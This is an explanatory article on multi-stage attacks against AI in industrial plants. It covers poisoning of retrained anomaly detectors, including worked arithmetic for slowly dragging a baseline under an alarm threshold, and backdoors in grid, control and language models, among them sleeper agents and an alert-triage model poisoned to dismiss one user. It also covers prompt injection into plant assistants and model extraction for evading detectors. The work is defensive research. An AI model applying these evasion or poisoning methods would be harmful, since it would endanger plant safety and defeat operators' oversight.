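# Multi-stage attacks on AI-enabled industrial systems: data poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection in combination

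## AI in industrial plants and the ways it can be attacked

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers and supervisory software that run the process in a factory, utility or power station. Engineers have used machine learning in such systems for years, mostly to predict equipment failures, catch abnormal behaviour and improve efficiency. They later added large language models to support decisions and take over routine tasks.

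These models depend on data or text from elsewhere, which gives attackers new ways to attack. They might corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning), reconstruct the model from its outputs (model extraction), or plant instructions in text that a language model reads (prompt injection). A multi-stage attack combines several of these. Each stage supplies something the next one needs, and the last affects the physical process.

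### From the sensor to the office

An imaginary waterworks draws water from a river, filters it, disinfects it with chlorine and pumps it to reservoirs around a town. A probe in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine concentration and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the concentration the engineers want, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. The probe, PLC and pump form a control loop, the basic unit of automation in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Such loops repeat every few milliseconds to every few minutes and can run without human intervention.

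The operators watch and command the plant through supervisory control and data acquisition software, or SCADA. Its server collects readings from the PLCs at fixed intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, shows them on a screen and can send new set points back down. (Strictly, NIST associates SCADA with scattered equipment such as a distribution network, and a "distributed control system" with a single site such as a treatment works. Real installations blur the two, and SCADA will stand for both here.)

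Readings also go into the historian, a database that stores years of the plant's measurements, such as chlorine levels, pump currents and valve positions. Engineers train many industrial models on this data.

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST describes these systems as typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, so a real waterworks may well lack one. This example assumes that the waterworks has one for its stored chlorine gas, which closes the supply when a detector finds a leak. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the control system, but some newer designs exchange data with it. The degree of separation greatly affects what an attacker can achieve.

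The ordinary office network sits above the plant floor. Staff use it to plan maintenance, order chemicals and analyse data they have copied from the historian.

### Where the AI sits

Engineers commonly describe this hierarchy with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from 0 (field devices) to 5 (the enterprise network). In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, used the model to map where AI is likely to appear. The right-hand column below condenses the map from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), and the middle column applies it to the waterworks.

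| Purdue level | In the waterworks | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine probe, dosing pump, valves | Supplies the data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC that runs the dosing pump | Small pre-trained models on some modern controllers, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA server and operators' screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators |
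| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, production management | Predictive maintenance from historian data; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise networks | Maintenance planning, purchasing, data analysis | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

Predictive models therefore sit mostly at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that staff have exported from the plant. The map covers both established and potential uses and gives no figures for how common each is.

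*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in industry, describes one such lower-level model, used for predictive maintenance of an industrial press. Its developers trained a recurrent neural network, which suits sequential data, on three years of readings of current, oil level, pressure, motor speed and temperature. The network learned the slow patterns of wear and predicted failures up to a month ahead.

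An anomaly detector works a little differently: it learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when measurements depart from it. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of readings *x* and then tries to rebuild them as *x̂*. After training on normal data it rebuilds normal readings well and strange ones badly, so the engineers set a threshold *τ* and the detector raises an alarm whenever

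‖*x* − *x̂*‖ > *τ*.

If the dosing pump speeds up while the chlorine reading stays flat, the error grows because the historian contains no similar combination. The detector learns what is normal only from its training data, not from water chemistry, and it accepts any deviation within the margin *τ*. Most attacks on such a detector exploit either the training data or the margin.

On the office side of a plant, AI works with text. Chigullapally and colleagues imagine a factory with five years of maintenance logs in which technicians have described the same pump fault in different words. A language model can recognise that these entries belong together and retrieve them. A similar assistant at the waterworks might read shift logs, manuals and supplier documents. A maintenance note is therefore a model input, even though it is not a control signal.

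The danger a model poses depends more on where its output goes than on its Purdue level. A maintenance model that only makes recommendations can affect a pump only if a person agrees to act on them. CISA warns that when a model changes control settings directly, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Assigning models to levels is also likely to become harder, because vendors increasingly build AI into the devices themselves, and some of those devices need an internet connection to work.

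### What each attack needs and what it yields

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks on AI by technique into eleven types. According to the guide, NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts them first by the kind of AI system and then by the attacker's aim, so the same technique can appear under several headings. For a plant, it is more useful to sort attacks by what the attacker needs access to, because the operators can find out who has that access. Four attacks matter most for plants.

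In **data poisoning**, the attacker alters the training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. In the waterworks, this requires access to the historian or to any copy of its data on the way to the people who train the models. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish poisoning that lowers accuracy across the board from poisoning that changes the answer for particular inputs. A backdoor is a more elaborate version of the second kind, in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. Poisoned data has no effect until someone trains a model on it and puts that model to work, but the fault then stays in the model even after the attacker has left. Tampering with the model file or the training program can have similar effects without changing the data, and Kiribuchi and colleagues classify that separately as model poisoning.

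In the textbook case of **model extraction**, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the outputs to infer how it is built, where its decision boundaries lie, or simply how to imitate it. The result is a surrogate model, an approximate copy on which the attacker can prepare later steps without interacting with the target. Researchers have also recovered part of a network's parameters through faults in memory hardware, and someone who holds the plant's data can train a similar model without querying the original. Extraction alone gives the attacker knowledge but changes nothing in the plant.

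In an **evasion** attack, the attacker leaves the model intact and changes its live inputs so that it gives a wrong answer. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes to the image too small for a person to see. An attacker who knows the inside of the model can calculate such changes directly, while one who sees only inputs and outputs has to search for them, often with many queries. In a plant, the live inputs are mostly sensor readings, so the attacker needs access somewhere between the probe and the model.

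**Prompt injection** requires the ability to place text where a language model will read it. The model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, so an attacker can put instructions in the material for the model to follow. In direct injection, the attacker types them into the system. In indirect injection, which is more relevant to a plant, the attacker puts them in a document, database or other source that the system consults. The possible harm depends on what the model is connected to. An assistant that can only write summaries may leak information or mislead its reader, while one with access to other software may carry out unauthorised actions there.

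These requirements place the attacks at different levels of the Purdue model. Poisoning and evasion of predictive models involve measurements, which originate at level 0 and are collected at level 3. Prompt injection requires a language model, and most of those are on the office network. An attacker who starts with a poisoned document and wants to affect the chlorine dose must cross several levels, which is the main reason to consider combined attacks.

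### Attack chains and adaptive attackers

An attack chain is a sequence in which the result of one attack supplies access or knowledge that the next one needs. For example, the office assistant at the waterworks might leak a description of the anomaly detector, which an attacker then uses to build a surrogate and find out which false readings would pass unnoticed. Without the leak, the later steps would be harder or impossible. If one person poisons the maintenance model and another tricks the office assistant in the same week, the two attacks are not a chain, because neither depends on the other.

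Kiribuchi and colleagues include such dependencies in their overview of attacks. For instance, attackers often use extraction to prepare for evasion, and compromising the surrounding computer system can open the way to many of the other attacks. The links come from research on AI systems in general, mostly on images, text and tables, so the overview shows which combinations are plausible but not whether any of them works in a plant.

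An adaptive attacker observes the system and its defences and chooses the next step accordingly. Testing a detector on a fixed, known attack only measures how well it works against an attacker who never reacts. Even if the detector catches every example in the test, an adaptive attacker would notice the alarms and try something else, so its results against that attacker can only be the same or worse.

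### How a plant differs from an office network

A wrong command at the waterworks changes what comes out of the tap, and machines there can't always be restarted on demand. Much of the advice for protecting office computers assumes that a machine can restart at any time and that the worst outcome is lost or stolen data. In environments like the waterworks, NIST puts human safety first, followed by protection of the process. Confidentiality usually ranks below integrity and availability. That order makes sense for a pump, but it may also mean that the process data an attacker could use to build a surrogate model get less protection than the commands do.

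The equipment is old by office standards. NIST gives a lifetime of three to five years for typical IT components and 10 to 15 years, sometimes more, for OT. Many older devices have no encryption, error logging or password protection, and may lack the memory to add them. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) also said in guidance for defence systems that legacy equipment may not support the controls that are standard in office IT, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

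A plant also has to keep running. Operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, the vendor and owner both test software updates before installation, and some updates require a halt in production. Chigullapally and colleagues report that plants therefore delay or skip updates. For the same reason, a plant that relies on an AI model for control needs another way to run before it can switch off a suspect model, whereas an office can switch off a chatbot immediately.

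Retraining is the difference most relevant to poisoning. The river warms in summer, operators replace worn pumps, and filters age, so the detector's model of normal operation eventually stops matching the plant, a problem engineers call drift. CISA lists drift among the main risks of AI in OT and recommends continually updating models with new plant data. This is sensible advice, but each update is another chance for falsified measurements to enter the training data, and a falsification that grows slowly enough can look like the drift that retraining is supposed to correct.

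### AI as the target and AI as the tool

"AI attack" has two meanings in discussions of industrial security. It can mean an attack on the plant's own AI, in which someone poisons its training data, extracts the model, feeds it false readings or inserts text for it to read. It can also mean an attack in which the intruder uses AI as a tool, and the target may be a controller that contains no AI. CISA asks operators to prepare for malicious activity against their AI systems and separately predicts more AI-enabled attacks on existing IT and OT. The NSA's October sheet, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* summarises it, makes the same distinction: AI built into OT gives attackers more to target, and attackers also use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster.

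If an attack would still work if the plant had no AI of its own, AI was only the attacker's tool, not the target.

Most of the recent warnings concern attackers who use AI rather than attacks on a plant's own AI. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies published an advisory on intruders who use AI against PLCs in sectors such as water, energy and manufacturing, according to SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*. The intruders used AI to generate scripts for breaking into exposed controllers and to help disguise their software as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies thought the likely purpose was long-term reconnaissance for future attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. As reported, these attacks don't require the victim to use any AI models. In a further alert on 30 November,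 CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving AI agents built for offensive work. The agency said these agents add speed and scale but don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*).

Such reports are therefore poor evidence that anyone is poisoning or extracting industrial models, but they are relevant to how hard it is to get into a plant's network. An attacker needs that access to alter a historian or intercept data between a probe and a detector, so if AI tools make access easier to get, they also make these attacks easier.

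## Poisoning of training data and models

Anyone who can alter the waterworks' recorded measurements, or the sensors behind them, can change what its anomaly detector accepts as normal. In published tests, some researchers report that such detectors resist poisoning, while others have ruined several of them with 1% bad data. Much of the difference comes from where in the plant the attacker can interfere.

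### How a detector learns and relearns

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, give the exact alarm rule for one autoencoder detector, which looks at short, overlapping stretches of several signals. For each moment *k* it compares the reading *y* of every signal *i* with the rebuilt value *ŷ* and keeps the largest error:

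*r*ₖ = maxᵢ |*ŷ*ₖ,ᵢ − *y*ₖ,ᵢ|

The detector then raises an alarm only if the smallest *r*ₖ in a window of several moments exceeds the threshold *τ*. This prevents false alarms from brief sensor spikes, but an attack escapes detection if the detector reconstructs it well at even one moment in each window.

Engineers retrain these detectors because plants' behavior drifts over time. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier tests on two datasets recorded at different times in the same plant, where drift had made a detector trained on the older data useless. They assume that engineers retrain only on data that raised no alarm. This keeps crude falsifications out of the training set but lets in any that the current detector misses, and the retrained detector may then miss slightly larger ones.

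As a toy example, suppose one sensor normally reads 100 units and the detector allows a margin of 10. An attacker who controls the sensor wants the detector to accept a false reading of 130. A sudden jump would raise an alarm, so the attacker adds 5 units a week. Each weekend, the engineers reset the baseline to that week's accepted reading.

| Week | Reported reading | Moving baseline | Gap to moving baseline | Gap to a fixed reference of 100 |
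|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 110 | 105 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 115 | 110 | 5 | 15 (alarm) |
| 4 | 120 | 115 | 5 | 20 (alarm) |
| 5 | 125 | 120 | 5 | 25 (alarm) |
| 6 | 130 | 125 | 5 | 30 (alarm) |

The moving baseline never raises an alarm, while a fixed reference raises one in week 3. But the fixed reference would also raise an alarm if the true value rose to 115 for a harmless reason, which is why engineers update baselines.

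Most retraining mixes old data with new, which slows the attack. If the baseline moves only a fraction *α* of the way towards each week's reading, and the false reading rises by *s* a week, the gap between the reading and the baseline climbs towards *s*/*α*. The attacker stays hidden only if *s* ≤ *ατ*. With *α* = 1/4 and a margin of *τ* = 10, the reading can rise by 2.5 units a week, so the same attack takes twelve weeks at a steady pace. Keeping more old data makes *α* smaller and the attack longer.

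The example leaves out two things that make real attacks harder. A real detector checks each signal against the others, so a false chlorine reading has to be consistent with the pump speed and flow. The controller also reacts to the false reading and changes the process while the attacker is still poisoning the detector.

### From resistant to poisonable

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, ran what they describe as the first poisoning tests on autoencoder detectors that are retrained during operation. Their attacker controls a sensor but can't get into the network between the PLC and the control room, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. This is more restrictive than in earlier evasion studies, where the attacker could send each a different value. The attacker is otherwise very strong, with full knowledge of the model's weights, settings and retraining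 schedule.

Kravchik and Shabtai used data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset holds 51 signals recorded every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. They chose ten attacks that falsify a sensor, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank overflows. They then tried two methods of poisoning the detector so that it would accept each attack. One moves the false signal in steps from normal operation towards the attack. The other, back-gradient optimisation, works backwards through the training process to estimate how a change in the poisoned data would change the finished model.

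Neither method worked on any of the ten attacks at full size. Most of these attacks pushed a sensor far outside the range the detector had seen in training, one of them by about 80% of that range. After Kravchik and Shabtai shrank the attacks, four of the ten evaded the detector, but small changes to it stopped all four. Adding two related sensors blocked three of them. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2 (on readings scaled from 0 to 1). When Kravchik and Shabtai halved the threshold, they could not find poisoned data that would hide this attack. They concluded that these detectors are hard to manipulate because physical processes tie the signals together so tightly, and suggested that the small size of the networks may also help.

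A year later, Kravchik and colleagues, working with Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, reported that the stepwise method with the shortest sequences had poisoned the detector for all seven SWaT attacks they tried. Each attack took between 1 and 11 poisoned samples, where a sample is a whole stretch of false signal rather than a single reading. With sequences of 10 to 30 time steps, the method still worked for six of the seven.

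Attack size may explain part of the reversal, but attacker knowledge can't, since it was complete in both papers. The 2020 paper used attacks as they were recorded. For the 2021 paper, the researchers didn't know what the sensors would have shown without each attack, so they recreated the attacks by applying the same kinds of change to normal data. No change was larger than the sensor's normal range. The two papers measure attack size on SWaT differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

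The detector also changed. The 2021 version had a last layer that limits its output, and the researchers trained it to a smaller error before the attack began. The number of sensors, which had looked decisive in 2020, seems to matter less. For two of the attacks, the 2021 detector used the same four signals, threshold and sequence length that had blocked poisoning the year before, but one or two poisoned samples were now enough for the attack to succeed. The likely causes are the construction of the attacks and the training of the detector, but the researchers did not vary them one at a time in either paper.

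The successful attacks have practical limits. On artificial signals, many needed several times more poisoned data than the original training set contained. The researchers found that, with unlimited time, they could make the detector accept almost any attack its last layer allowed. They capped each attempt at 300 rounds, however, because real drift or an attentive operator would probably spoil a longer one. All of these tests used recorded or artificial data, in which the rest of the plant does not respond when the attacker alters a reading.

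*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) deals with that last problem by adding a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers often use as a test case. The paper reports that the simulation "highlights the challenges of poisoning dynamically controlled systems". Poisoning is probably harder there because the simulated controller responds to the false reading, which changes other signals so that the attacker's prepared sequence no longer fits them. The group's manuscript, *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended*, also adds attacks from two water-distribution datasets, one simulated and one from a physical testbed, and examines whether poison prepared against one detector transfers to another with different settings or a different architecture. Transfer matters because few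 real attackers would have the complete knowledge that the earlier papers assume.

### Contaminating the archive directly

An attacker who can edit the historian, or an export on its way to the model's developers, doesn't have to get poisoned records past the detector first. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained eleven detectors on SWaT data that was supposed to contain only normal operation, and contaminated it in three ways: adding randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal, adding the attack records closest to the average normal state, and adding small random noise to some of the normal records. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the size of the clean training set. Contaminated records can also get in without an attacker, for instance when someone mislabels the start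 of an incident.

The table gives their results. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the largest fall in F1 across all types and amounts of contamination.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
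| Local outlier factor | Density compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Spread of the angles to its neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a single reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
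| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Departure from the main linear patterns | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram score | Rarity of each value taken separately | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance to groups of normal records | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating it with random splits | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust estimate of the centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

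Adding random attack records equal to only 1% of the clean data cut the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.881 to about 0.440 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.848 to about 0.335. The plain autoencoder declined more slowly, to about 0.566 at 10%. Random noise had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise strength and warn against reading this as general resistance to corrupted sensors.

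The pattern makes sense given how the detectors work. A nearest-neighbour detector accepts a reading if the training data contains a few similar ones, so a handful of attack records in that data can lead it to accept a similar attack later. PCA summarises the whole dataset in a few broad patterns, which a small number of stray records barely shift. However, PCA misses more attacks even without poisoning.

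These attackers know less about the model than Kravchik's but still do a lot of damage, because they write directly into the training set. The test favours them, however, because Ozbek and colleagues divided the records at random for ten of the eleven detectors. An injected attack record may therefore come from the same incident as a test record, perhaps only moments apart, and a real attacker would rarely have records so similar to those of the later attack. On the other hand, the attack could have been stronger, since nobody optimised the poison against a particular detector and the data used to set the alarm threshold stayed clean. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors, so PCA's good result applies to crude contamination and probably not to a skilled opponent.

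### Backdoors in industrial models

The attacks described so far make a detector more tolerant, either in general or of one particular event. To use a backdoor, an attacker usually needs access first to the training process and later to the live inputs, where the trigger has to appear.

*Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, describes how a combination of actuator states, such as pump and valve positions, can trigger a backdoor in an autoencoder detector. Each state may be ordinary on its own, so someone who inspects the training data one signal at a time would probably notice nothing unusual.

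The survey also describes an attack on a power grid stability model, which predicts whether generators will stay in step with one another after a disturbance such as a short circuit. Tang and Xiao planted a backdoor in a neural network that makes this prediction. In their experiment, the network remained as accurate on normal cases but gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer when the trigger appeared. They discuss a blackout as a possible consequence, because the protection may not disconnect generators in time if an unstable grid passes as stable.

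Backdoors in controllers could have more direct effects, because a controller's output goes to the equipment. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards which actions work. Jiang and colleagues, also covered in Kim's survey, studied a "safe" version in which designers write the safety limits in a formal language and reward the controller for keeping well within them. Poisoning a limited amount of the training data produced controllers that behaved normally under typical conditions but broke the safety limits when the trigger appeared. The written limits did not prevent this because the controller had learned to respect them only through its poisoned training.

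It is less clear how much of the training data an attacker must poison to plant a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) tested models that detect and locate faults in electrical networks and report success "even with 10% of poisoning". For a plant with three years of records, that would mean altering more than three months of them, which would be much easier for whoever prepares the dataset than for an outsider.

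Some studies assume that the attacker controls training. In *BadTime* (2025), the victim sends its data and model design for training to an outside company that the attacker runs. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure but not the architecture, which the victim can inspect. Later, a short pattern in a few sensor readings makes the model produce a forecast chosen by the attacker. *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to detectors that read computer logs, using a trigger that makes a sequence with abnormal entries pass as normal. It was tested on these logs and not on data from a physical process, so it is more relevant to the servers around a plant than to physical equipment such as pumps.

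Federated learning gives attackers another way to poison a model. Several sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Each site trains locally and sends only its changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. One dishonest site can send harmful changes without seeing anyone else's data. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who create fake participants to raise their chances of selection, and others who hide their changes in the random noise that some systems add for privacy. A utility that joins such a scheme therefore keeps its measurements to itself but has to trust the other members' training.

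### Poisoned language models

A larger training dataset does not necessarily make a language model harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens (word fragments) to 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, the largest dataset would have required about forty times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

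The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. This case is more relevant to a plant, which is unlikely to train a language model from scratch but might fine-tune one on its maintenance logs. The backdoor was simple, though, so the figure of 250 may not hold for more complicated behaviour. It also doesn't apply to sensor models, which use different data and training.

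*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) considers how a poisoned model might reach critical infrastructure. In its scenario, a security team uses a language model to sort its IT alerts, about 90% of which need no action. The team switches to a fine-tuned version of the model that scores better on a security benchmark, but someone has trained that version to dismiss every alert about a particular user.

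To test this, they fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion), on artificial alerts. The clean dataset had 850 benign and 150 malicious alerts. The poisoned version added 100 malicious alerts about the chosen user, all labelled benign.

| Training | Accuracy, Llama / Qwen | Chosen user's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% / 17.3% | 0% / 0% |
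| Clean fine-tuning | 96% / 86% | 20% / 71% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% / 82.7% | 100% / 100% |

The 100% dismissal rate overstates the effect of poisoning, because Qwen dismissed 71% of these alerts even after clean training. Poisoning added only the remaining 29 percentage points. The accuracy figures are also weak evidence that the poisoned models still worked properly for other users. With 85% of the alerts benign, a model that called everything benign would score about 85%, which is better than 82.7%. Karlsen and Eilertsen give no separate figure for malicious alerts about other users, so their results don't show whether poisoning produced a precise backdoor or a model that dismisses nearly everything.

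The scenario is still plausible because the team compares the poisoned model only with its untuned predecessor, which scored about 18%. If the team had compared the poisoned Llama model with one fine-tuned on clean data, a gap of 13 percentage points would have given it a reason to investigate. Attackers can also poison the documents a model retrieves or the memory an agent keeps, and neither attack requires training the model.

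### Defences and their measured limits

The easiest defence against a slowly shifting sensor is to lower the alarm threshold. Kravchik and colleagues found that on SWaT they could lower it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. When they tested three of the attacks at 0.1, poisoning became harder and often failed, although the stepwise method still succeeded for two of the three at every sequence length. In a noisier plant, it may not be possible to lower the threshold as far without causing false alarms.

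Longer sequences also make poisoning harder, because the attacker has to keep a longer stretch of signal consistent. Going from 2 to 30 time steps raised the number of poisoned samples used in the successful stepwise attacks from 1–11 to 5–39. Ordinary detection was only slightly worse, with an average F1 of 0.828 at 30 steps against 0.846 for single readings. But six of the seven attacks still succeeded, so longer sequences mostly just delay the attacker.

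Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side, one using short sequences and one using long ones, so that an attacker had to fool both. They tested this only on artificial signals. For the larger of two attack sizes, the attacker needed 62 poisoned samples, compared with 8 against the short detector alone and 5 against the long one. The attack still succeeded, but a longer attack gives operators more chances to notice a problem with the sensor.

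None of this does much against an attacker who can write to the archive, because data written there directly doesn't have to get past the alarm. The choice of detector matters more in that case. In tests by Ozbek and colleagues, PCA's F1 score never fell by more than 0.045 under poisoning, and the model trained in 1.5 seconds. With clean data, however, it missed 31% of attack records, against 20% for the LSTM autoencoder. An operator who trusts the archive would prefer the autoencoder, but one who doesn't might reasonably choose PCA despite its higher miss rate on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues also recommend integrity controls for training data, but they didn't test them.

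As the fixed reference in the toy example suggests, engineers could also keep an old copy of the detector that nobody retrains, and investigate when it disagrees with the current one. This catches slow dragging only if the copy dates from before the attack and the attacker can't alter it. Drift in the plant made an old detector useless in earlier tests, which suggests that engineers would have to renew the reference from time to time, using data they have checked by other means, such as laboratory samples of the water.

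Backdoors are harder to find, because a model can pass every ordinary accuracy test and still contain one. Further training on clean data may not remove it. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite work on "sleeper agents", language models whose backdoors survived standard safety training. Explanations of which inputs led to a model's answer aren't a reliable check either, as Kim and colleagues describe an attack that falsifies them without changing the predictions. For the alert-sorting model, a team could take known malicious alerts, change only the user's name and see whether the classification changes. This test would expose the backdoor in Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment if the team tried the right name, but it would miss a backdoor that depends on a detail the team didn't vary.

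## Extraction of models and process knowledge

Kravchik and colleagues assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector. A real attacker could get some of that knowledge through model extraction. In the industrial studies, however, attackers have mostly taken the simpler approach of recording the plant's data and training their own model on it, without querying the original.

### Copying a model through its answers

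To extract a model by queries, the attacker sends it inputs, records the outputs and trains a surrogate on the pairs. For some simple models the attacker can even calculate the copy exactly. Suppose a maintenance model takes one input, a pump's vibration *x* on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns the probability *p* that the pump will fail:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*wx* + *b*)))

The attacker can find the unknown *w* and *b* by rearranging the formula to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *wx* + *b*, which turns each answer into a linear equation. If the model returns 11.9% for *x* = 0 and 73.1% for *x* = 1, then *b* = −2 and *w* + *b* = 1, so *w* = 3. Two queries are enough for a perfect copy, and a model of this type with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1.

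*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) largely started research on extraction as a practical attack, although it built on older work in learning theory. The researchers trained target models in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML, two online services that trained models for customers and answered queries to them, and then copied the models through the query interface alone. For four models, the copies matched the originals on every tested input after 650 to 4,013 queries, which took between 70 seconds and 35 minutes. Two of the four were decision trees, which have no equation to solve, so the researchers used the confidence values in the answers to tell the branches apart.

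*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers now use earlier answers to choose more informative queries, and that researchers have extended extraction to language models, driving systems and reinforcement learning. There is still no adequate theory of how much of a model an attacker can recover under given constraints, so a plant owner can't look up a safe number of queries.

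### Fidelity and the alarm threshold

Fidelity measures how closely a copy follows the original. In the form that Kim and colleagues give, it is the share of test inputs on which the two agree:

fidelity = (number of inputs *x* in the test set with copy(*x*) = original(*x*)) / (number of inputs in the test set)

An extracted model is judged by how closely it matches the original, not by whether its outputs are correct. A faithful copy misses the same attacks as the original, which is what an attacker needs to find the original's blind spots.

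A high fidelity score can still mean very little. For example, the waterworks' anomaly detector might raise an alarm on 10 of 1,000 test readings and come close to the alarm threshold on another 10. A copy that never raises an alarm would agree with the original on 990 readings, giving it a fidelity of 0.99. But it would agree on only half of the 20 readings that triggered or nearly triggered an alarm, which is no better than chance.

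Tramèr and colleagues used two error measures partly for this reason, one for inputs that resemble the training data and one for inputs drawn at random from everything the model accepts. For a plant, the second measure doesn't fully solve the problem, because most random combinations of readings are physically impossible, such as full flow through a closed valve. A useful test would concentrate on plausible readings close to the threshold.

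An attacker can compensate for an inaccurate copy of a detector by leaving a margin. Suppose the real detector raises an alarm above an error of 0.2 and the copy's estimate of that error is never off by more than 0.03. Any false reading that the copy scores at 0.17 or less will then also pass the real detector. The margin reduces how much the attacker can manipulate the readings. The attacker also has to know how inaccurate the copy can be, and it is probably least accurate for unusual readings, which are rare in its training data.

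The formula needs adjusting for models that return a number instead of a label. Two models that estimate a voltage will rarely agree to the last decimal place, so a tester has to set a tolerance or report the average difference.

### Side channels on edge hardware

Some models run on edge devices, which are small computers next to the equipment. A chip's power draw, timing and electromagnetic emissions vary with the calculations it performs. An attacker can use these variations to infer parts of a neural network, such as its layer structure, without relying on its outputs. Zhao and colleagues list electromagnetic and cache-timing attacks among the known threats to edge computing.

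Kim and colleagues cover several such studies. Chandrasekar and colleagues used side channels on edge devices such as FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, because extraction by queries took so many resources. Zhang and colleagues attacked FPGAs in the cloud by placing a malicious circuit there to observe the victim's model. The attacker doesn't have to be near the device but does have to get a circuit onto the hardware.

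In a plant, the most likely targets are the small pre-trained models on modern controllers. An intruder who can hold a probe to the dosing pump's controller can probably do more direct damage, for example by changing its program. Extracting the model makes more sense if a vendor ships the same one to many customers. An attacker could then buy one unit and examine it on a workbench, without access to any plant or the risk of setting off an alarm. The model extracted from that unit is less useful if each plant retrains the model on its own data.

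### Surrogates of industrial models

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quantity no instrument measures directly. The waterworks might use one to estimate the level of a disinfection by-product between weekly laboratory tests, from temperature, flow and chlorine readings. Guo and colleagues, as summarised by Kim and colleagues, considered an attacker who can't access the soft sensor but builds a substitute and combines it with knowledge of the process to work out false inputs. Yin and colleagues found that misleading inputs can also work across industrial models with different tasks, such as fault detection and soft sensing, so a substitute may be useful even if it is not a close copy.

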